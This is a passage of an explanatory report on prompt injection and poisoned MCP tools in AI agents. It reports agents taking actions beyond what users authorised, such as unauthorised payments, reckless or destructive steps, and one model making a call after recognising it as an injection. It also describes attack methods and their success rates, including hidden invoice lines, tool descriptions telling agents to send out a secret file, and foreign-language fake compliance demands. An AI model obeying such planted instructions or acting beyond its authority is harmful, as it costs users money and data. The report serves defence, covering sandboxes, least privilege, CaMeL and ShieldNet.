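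Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. They concluded that more capable models might not solve the problem, but the models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025. OpenAI trained Astra specifically to be careful with consequential actions, and its results suggest that this training helps a good deal.

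### Adding an attacker

ToolEmu's tests involve a well-meaning user and no attacker. In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) added attackers to everyday tasks in a simulated environment for food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. They ran seven agents on 750 tasks and counted a failure when the agent broke the safety rule chosen for the task. In one case, the agent recognised the customer's allergy but ordered something containing the allergen because the product data was false. A model judged each run, and two people checked every verdict and corrected fewer than 5%, so mistaken judgements are less of a concern than in ToolEmu.

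Averaged over all tasks, the attacks succeeded 25% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. These averages combine attackers with very different abilities. Some could only plant text where the agent would come across it, such as in a product description. Others could falsify tools' replies or rewrite the agent's governing instructions, and such attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against four of the models.

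Someone who sends a doctored invoice has about as much access as someone who writes a product description. In the in-store tasks, planted text of that kind worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 16% of the time. That rate is a better guide for the furniture maker than the overall average. The furniture maker's own staff could also be a risk. In the travel tasks, some agents helped a user pay from someone else's account because the user claimed to have the right to.

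### Malicious tools that really run

If a test uses working tools, the tester can check for damage directly instead of asking a model to judge. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, gave eight models working tools with poisoned descriptions in an isolated environment. They counted an attack as successful only if it left physical evidence, such as a new file or an entry in a server's log. Success rates ranged from 72.3% to 99.7%, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. The agents also completed the user's own request in more than 90% of runs, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Some agents carried out the hidden instruction, noticed the result and reversed it, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

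Shaikh and Montaruli, who also tested the pattern scanner, ran a much larger experiment in July 2026. They connected each agent to two MCP servers. One offered five legitimate tools for handling files and exchanging data over the web. The other supplied the attack, usually in a tool's description. A shared folder held a file with a planted secret, and a test server stood in for the attacker's computer and logged every request it received. The user's request was always harmless. In one simple scenario, the poisoned description contained an instruction to read the secret file and send its contents to the attacker's address.

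The test covered every combination of 12 frameworks (counting OpenAI's plain API as one), 18 models and 45 scenarios, or 9,720 trials. Errors ended 237 trials and another 268 were skipped, which left 9,215 with a verdict. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of those. A second run of the whole set changed that rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 465 trials (0.4%) with Claude Fable 5 and 245 of 493 (49.7%) with Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks has a mechanism for detecting poisoned descriptions, and the two lowest rates were unintended effects of the frameworks' designs. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked the scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing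 call that the attack required.

Newer models aren't always safer. Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 1.9%, compared with 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway, a gap like the one Tang and colleagues describe.

The scanner's failure to catch demands in Chinese or German matters more than its failure to catch instructions in invisible characters. Chinese or German demands that posed as a compulsory compliance step succeeded in 66.0% of trials, while no model followed instructions in invisible characters in 209 trials.

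### What counts as a successful attack

Shaikh and Montaruli count a trial as a success if the agent made a call that served the attack, even if nothing left the computer. Stricter criteria give much lower success rates for the same trials.

| Criterion | Trials | Share of 9,215 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on the attacker's instructions | 2,113 | 22.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's test server | 742 | 8.1% |
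| The request contained the secret | 255 | 2.8% |

The share of attacks that were harmful may be higher than 2.8%, because the experiment's design ruled out network contact in most of the 1,371 successes that lacked it. In 1,067 of these successes, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. That server recorded the call and returned a dummy reply without contacting the test server. In a real attack, whoever ran the malicious server would already have had everything the agent put into the call. In another 290, the agent read a planted file, which needs no network, and in the remaining 14 it called a tool that the scenario had forbidden.

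The right criterion depends on the decision. If the furniture maker is choosing a model, the broad count is the most useful, because it shows how often the model followed the attacker's instructions. If the company wants to know whether its network restrictions work, it should count the requests that got out.

Testers also need a rule for counting trials that end in errors. The provider's content filter stopped some of Fable 5's trials before the model produced any output, and Shaikh and Montaruli exclude these. If they had counted them as successes for the attacker, Fable 5's rate would have been 13.5%. That would be unfair to the model, since the agent did nothing harmful, but an agent that stops this way still leaves a company's invoices unpaid.

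### Newer models and repeated attempts

Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques, and they acknowledge that some models may have done well because their training included similar attacks. Real attackers can adapt their methods. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automatically refined malicious tools using records of earlier runs. The resulting attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time on the model used to refine them and 24.5% of the time on four others.

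A model that resists attackers can still be careless. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and it extends the model's results on malicious attacks to Fable 5. It also reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. The furniture maker would therefore have to test such a model with conflicting invoices as well as poisoned tools.

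For GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan used 1,810 selected indirect prompt injections from coding, computer use and tool use. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, an 8.5% chance of success over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and most attackers are less skilled than the people who wrote the attacks Gray Swan selected. But at that rate, an attacker with their skill who sent the furniture maker one doctored invoice a week would have roughly a one in four chance of success within a year.

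## Limiting what a tool call can do

Even the best result in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment leaves a company exposed to repeated attacks. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of its encounters with an attack. At that rate, an agent has about a 33% chance of failing at least once in 100 encounters, if the encounters are independent.

In practice, an attacker who finds a message that works will send it again, and 100 copies of a message the model always refuses add no risk. The rate can also change whenever the provider updates the model, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that no provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection. The furniture maker therefore has to decide how much damage its agent could do when it fails.

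### Containment sandboxes

"Sandbox" has two meanings in this field. ToolEmu is an emulated sandbox, in which a model generates the tools' replies during a test. It offers no protection once an agent has access to a real bank account. A containment sandbox runs real code but restricts the files, networks and credentials that the code can reach. Liu and colleagues confuse the two in their survey by citing ToolEmu as isolation that limits damage. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents misjudge the side effects of valid calls, which is closer to its purpose.

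Suppose the furniture maker runs its new invoice reader in a container that can open only the folder of scans and has no network access. A backdoor in the reader then can't copy the ledger to a server abroad. The company has to set this up itself, because the security policy of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project leaves isolation to whoever deploys a server. A server that an MCP client starts on the same computer may run with the same privileges as the client.

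The container does not stop a malicious reader from returning a false total or a hidden instruction, which the agent may act on with its other tools. Poisoned tool descriptions also reach the model wherever the tools run. Shaikh and Montaruli make this point about smolagents, which can run code in containers but had the highest attack success rate (34.4%) of the 12 frameworks they tested. They attribute this rate to the way smolagents presents tools to the model as Python code.

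Isolation also slows an agent down. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that isolates the apps an agent uses from one another. For roughly three-quarters of the test queries, it took less than 30% longer than a similar system without isolation, and the overhead grew with the number of apps a query needed. These results come from a prototype that was not optimised for speed, and they leave out the time a person would spend answering permission requests, because the test granted them all automatically.

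### Least privilege

Yang and colleagues observe that companies often give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks don't stall. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The furniture maker could allow payments only to known suppliers, with a limit of €500 per payment and three payments a day. It could then lose at most €1,500 a day through payments, whatever the model does.

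The line of white text that names a new bank account now fails, provided the supplier list includes account numbers and the agent can't edit it. Most of the remaining risk comes from mistakes in payments to known suppliers, such as paying an invoice twice, and the company has a fair chance of recovering that money.

Limits on tool calls have to be enforced outside the model. A rule in the prompt against payments above €500 is only one more instruction, and a hidden instruction might lead the model to ignore it. The bank or the payment server should refuse any payment above the limit.

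A limit on the number of payments can fail if copies of the payment server keep separate counts. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions, so any copy of a server can handle any request. With four copies, a limit of three payments a day would let the agent make 12 and lose €6,000. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers, who must now check every request.

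Kale, who builds agent systems, is particularly concerned about handles, such as the number of a draft transfer. A handle is a string in the agent's conversation, and anyone who can read or insert that string may be able to use it. For example, a hidden line in an email could give the invoice agent the handle of a different draft. To prevent this, the server has to check on every call that the caller is entitled to that draft.

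Restricting the agent's credentials doesn't help if outsiders can call the tool directly. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which 40.55% had no authentication.

Tight limits create extra work for people. The two conflicting timber invoices in the ToolEmu example, for €1,400 and €4,100, both exceed the cap, so the bookkeeper would have to handle either one by hand. A higher cap saves work but raises the worst possible loss in proportion. The cap also restricts only payments, so an agent that is allowed to send mail can still attach the payment ledger to a reply.

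### User confirmation

The company could allow larger payments if a person approves each one. A bookkeeper who sees an unfamiliar account number can then stop the transfer.

How well approval works depends on what the bookkeeper sees. Agno, another of the 12 frameworks, has a setting that makes it ask the user before running a tool. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the user confirms the action without learning what prompted it. "Pay the timber supplier €480" looks routine even if the instruction came from a line of white text in an email. A more useful approval request would show the account number, mark it as new and identify the email it came from.

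Approving a tool call also doesn't control what the tool's code does afterwards. Users of postmark-mcp could have approved every email and still sent copies to the attacker, because the server itself added the attacker as a recipient.

Confirmation requests take up the user's attention, and someone who approves dozens of ordinary payments a day will probably start approving them without reading them. If the model decides when to ask, it interrupts the user less, but safety again depends on its judgement. OpenAI's confirmation policy worked that way, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made some unauthorised transactions under it. A payment server can instead hold every transfer above €500 for approval, whether or not the model notices a problem.

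### Tracking untrusted data

Another approach is to track where each piece of data came from and use that to decide which calls may run. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter that executes the agent's plan.

The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a Python program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks that origin against a security policy before each tool call.

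For the invoice agent, the planner might write a program that fetches the day's emails, has the quarantined model extract the supplier's name and amount from each invoice, looks up the account number in the company's records and calls the payment tool. The white line may corrupt what the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a call to the program. If the program took the account number from the email instead, the interpreter could block the payment because the policy allows account numbers only from company records.

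Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with injection attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance", but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a "comparatively modest utility cost". The 2026 paper also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: removing tools the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The loss in task performance may shrink, since the planner writes code and newer models do that better.

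CaMeL's protection has gaps. The hidden line can still change a value that the policy accepts from an email, such as the amount due. The planner also needs descriptions of the tools, so a poisoned description could reach the only trusted model. The interpreter checks only the call to a tool, so it can't stop malicious code inside the tool.

Yang and colleagues propose a stricter rule. The software would tag all outside content as tainted, follow the taint through the model's reasoning, and block any tainted attempt to send mail or change data until a person approves it or the system cleans the input. They acknowledge that a model can lose the tags when it paraphrases. This is less of a problem in CaMeL because its interpreter can label everything the quarantined model returns as untrusted, regardless of wording.

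For an agent that pays emailed invoices, the stricter rule would block almost every payment, because the amount always comes from outside. The furniture maker would need a separate rule for each argument. Amounts could come from invoices, up to the cap, but account numbers could come only from its own records. Someone has to write those rules and keep them up to date.

### Detecting malicious code from network traffic

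A malicious tool can also do harm within its permissions. An invoice reader that needs the internet to download scans can use the same connection to send them elsewhere. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such tools that examines their network traffic and ignores their descriptions and replies.

Researchers added malicious code to the tools of 139 real MCP servers, covering 29 kinds of attack. The altered tools kept their original descriptions and returned the same results. The researchers' system, ShieldNet, records network traffic while a tool runs, decrypts web requests through a proxy on the same computer, and turns the record into a list of events, such as a lookup of a web address. A small language model trained on such lists then classifies the run as harmless or as one of the known kinds of attack.

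The main test used 109 servers that were not in the detector's training data. The table's figures for the share of malicious tools caught are derived from the study's false-alarm rates and balanced accuracy, which is the average of that share and the share of harmless tools cleared.

| Detector | What it examines | Malicious tools caught | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions and other metadata | about 1% | 0.9% |
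| GPT-5.2 | The agent's calls and the replies | about 1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | about 81% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | about 82% | 26.5% |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 99.6% | 2.2% |

The first two rows are unsurprising because the researchers changed nothing in those detectors' input. The large general models raised many false alarms because they misclassified routine messages between containers as an attacker searching the network.

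About 95% of the test cases were malicious, but malicious tools are rare in practice. If three tools in 1,000 were malicious, roughly ESET's rate for skills, ShieldNet would catch all three but also flag about 22 harmless ones. A person would still have to investigate all of these roughly 25 tools, though the simple pattern scanner would flag many more.

ShieldNet detects attacks but doesn't block them. A version that watches traffic as it arrives caught 99.4% of malicious runs and flagged 2.9% of harmless ones. Its alerts came on average 5.8 seconds after the attack had finished, by which time a small file would already have been sent out. Analyzing traffic in shorter windows cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised the false-alarm rate to 16.5%.

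The time overhead was 21%, the lowest of the network-based methods. The method also reduces privacy, because the proxy has to decrypt the computer's web traffic. When Yuan and colleagues left decryption out, the detector flagged 89.7% of harmless tools.

The method can't detect code that runs on someone else's server or a tool that only deletes local files. Yuan and colleagues tested it only on attacks that start at every call, not on backdoors that wait for a certain date. It might also have missed postmark-mcp, which secretly copied emails by adding an extra recipient to messages it was supposed to send.

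### Models that guard other models

An operating system can check whether an agent may delete a file, but not whether the instruction to delete it came from the user or from an injected line. Yang and colleagues conclude that isolation can't detect calls that are permitted but harmful. In several recent designs, a second model reviews each call before it runs. Yang and colleagues object that this model has to read the same tainted text as the agent, so the same injection can mislead both.

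Yet they propose a supervisor model themselves. In their design, a worker model suggests a tool call, and an isolated supervisor examines the call, its arguments and the prompt history before the call runs. Isolating the supervisor doesn't resolve their own objection, because the arguments and the history can contain the attacker's words. They combine the supervisor with fixed controls on tools and data, so it wouldn't be the only barrier, but they report no test of the design.

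A guard's value depends on how often it fails on the same attacks as the agent. Suppose the agent fails in 0.4% of encounters and the guard misses one in ten of the resulting calls, regardless of how the attack is worded. The combined failure rate is then 0.04%, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 encounters drops from 33% to about 4%. If every text that fools the agent also fools the guard, the chance stays at 33%.

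The evidence suggests that an agent and its reviewer would not always fail together. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an injection and then made the call anyway. A reviewer able to block the call could have acted on that judgement. The verifier that Tang and colleagues tested ran on the same model as the agent and still prevented many risky actions, although no attacker was trying to fool it.

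A guard can also read less than the agent does. If it receives only the user's request, the account number and the amount, a hidden line has almost no way to reach it. Yang and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against a guard that reads everything. But a guard that can't open the invoice can't tell whether €480 is the right amount.

### Who should enforce the limits

None of the 12 frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli reported security problems to four organisations in five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five.

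The maintainers of MCP's software development kit (SDK), the code library developers use to build clients and servers, replied that protection against changed tools comes from "host-side review of tool calls". That makes the application running the agent responsible for this protection. LangChain, whose framework many such applications use, answered that its library should pass on what a server sends unchanged and was the wrong place to validate it. It closed a second report, about tool inputs that skipped a format check, as working as intended.

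Microsoft rejected a report about its AutoGen framework, saying that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. The company behind the Haystack framework, deepset, also expects users to vet outside servers, but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

LangChain's position is reasonable, since a library that silently alters descriptions could break legitimate tools. Microsoft's is weaker, because in a supply-chain attack the attacker does control the server. The replies leave protection to application developers and users. Shaikh and Montaruli argue that frameworks could at least record descriptions, report changes and scan for obvious instructions, all with very little computing time. This would help but would not stop every attack, since their own scanner missed more than half of them.

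The security firm OX and Anthropic had a similar dispute in April 2026 over stdio, in which an MCP client starts a server on its own computer by running a command from its configuration. OX found that the official SDKs would run any command in the configuration, even if it didn't start an MCP server. In GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, users could supply the command, which gave them control of the machine running the agent.

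OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the firm ran commands on six production platforms. The 200,000 figure is the firm's upper estimate of vulnerable installations, and OX sells products that detect the problem. But the makers of LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT have patched their software, which is good evidence that those products were vulnerable.

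Anthropic declined to change the design. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, it told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". By OX's account, Anthropic also considered the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio. A further reason, given in the MCP project's policy, is that starting a malicious local server already lets it run any code.

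OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the same weakness. It wants the SDKs to run only commands from an approved list or a declared manifest, so that one change would protect every project built on them.

Anthropic's point about permission applies to a coding program that asks its user before changing a configuration file, but not to a web service where a stranger supplies the command and the owner never sees a request. OX also reports that an attack on Windsurf, a coding program, needed no user interaction. A list of approved commands in the SDKs would therefore reduce the number of developers who expose their machines by accident, but it would have to cover a command's arguments as well as its name. A flaw OX reported in a product called Upsonic let attackers get around such a list by passing harmful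 arguments to an approved command.
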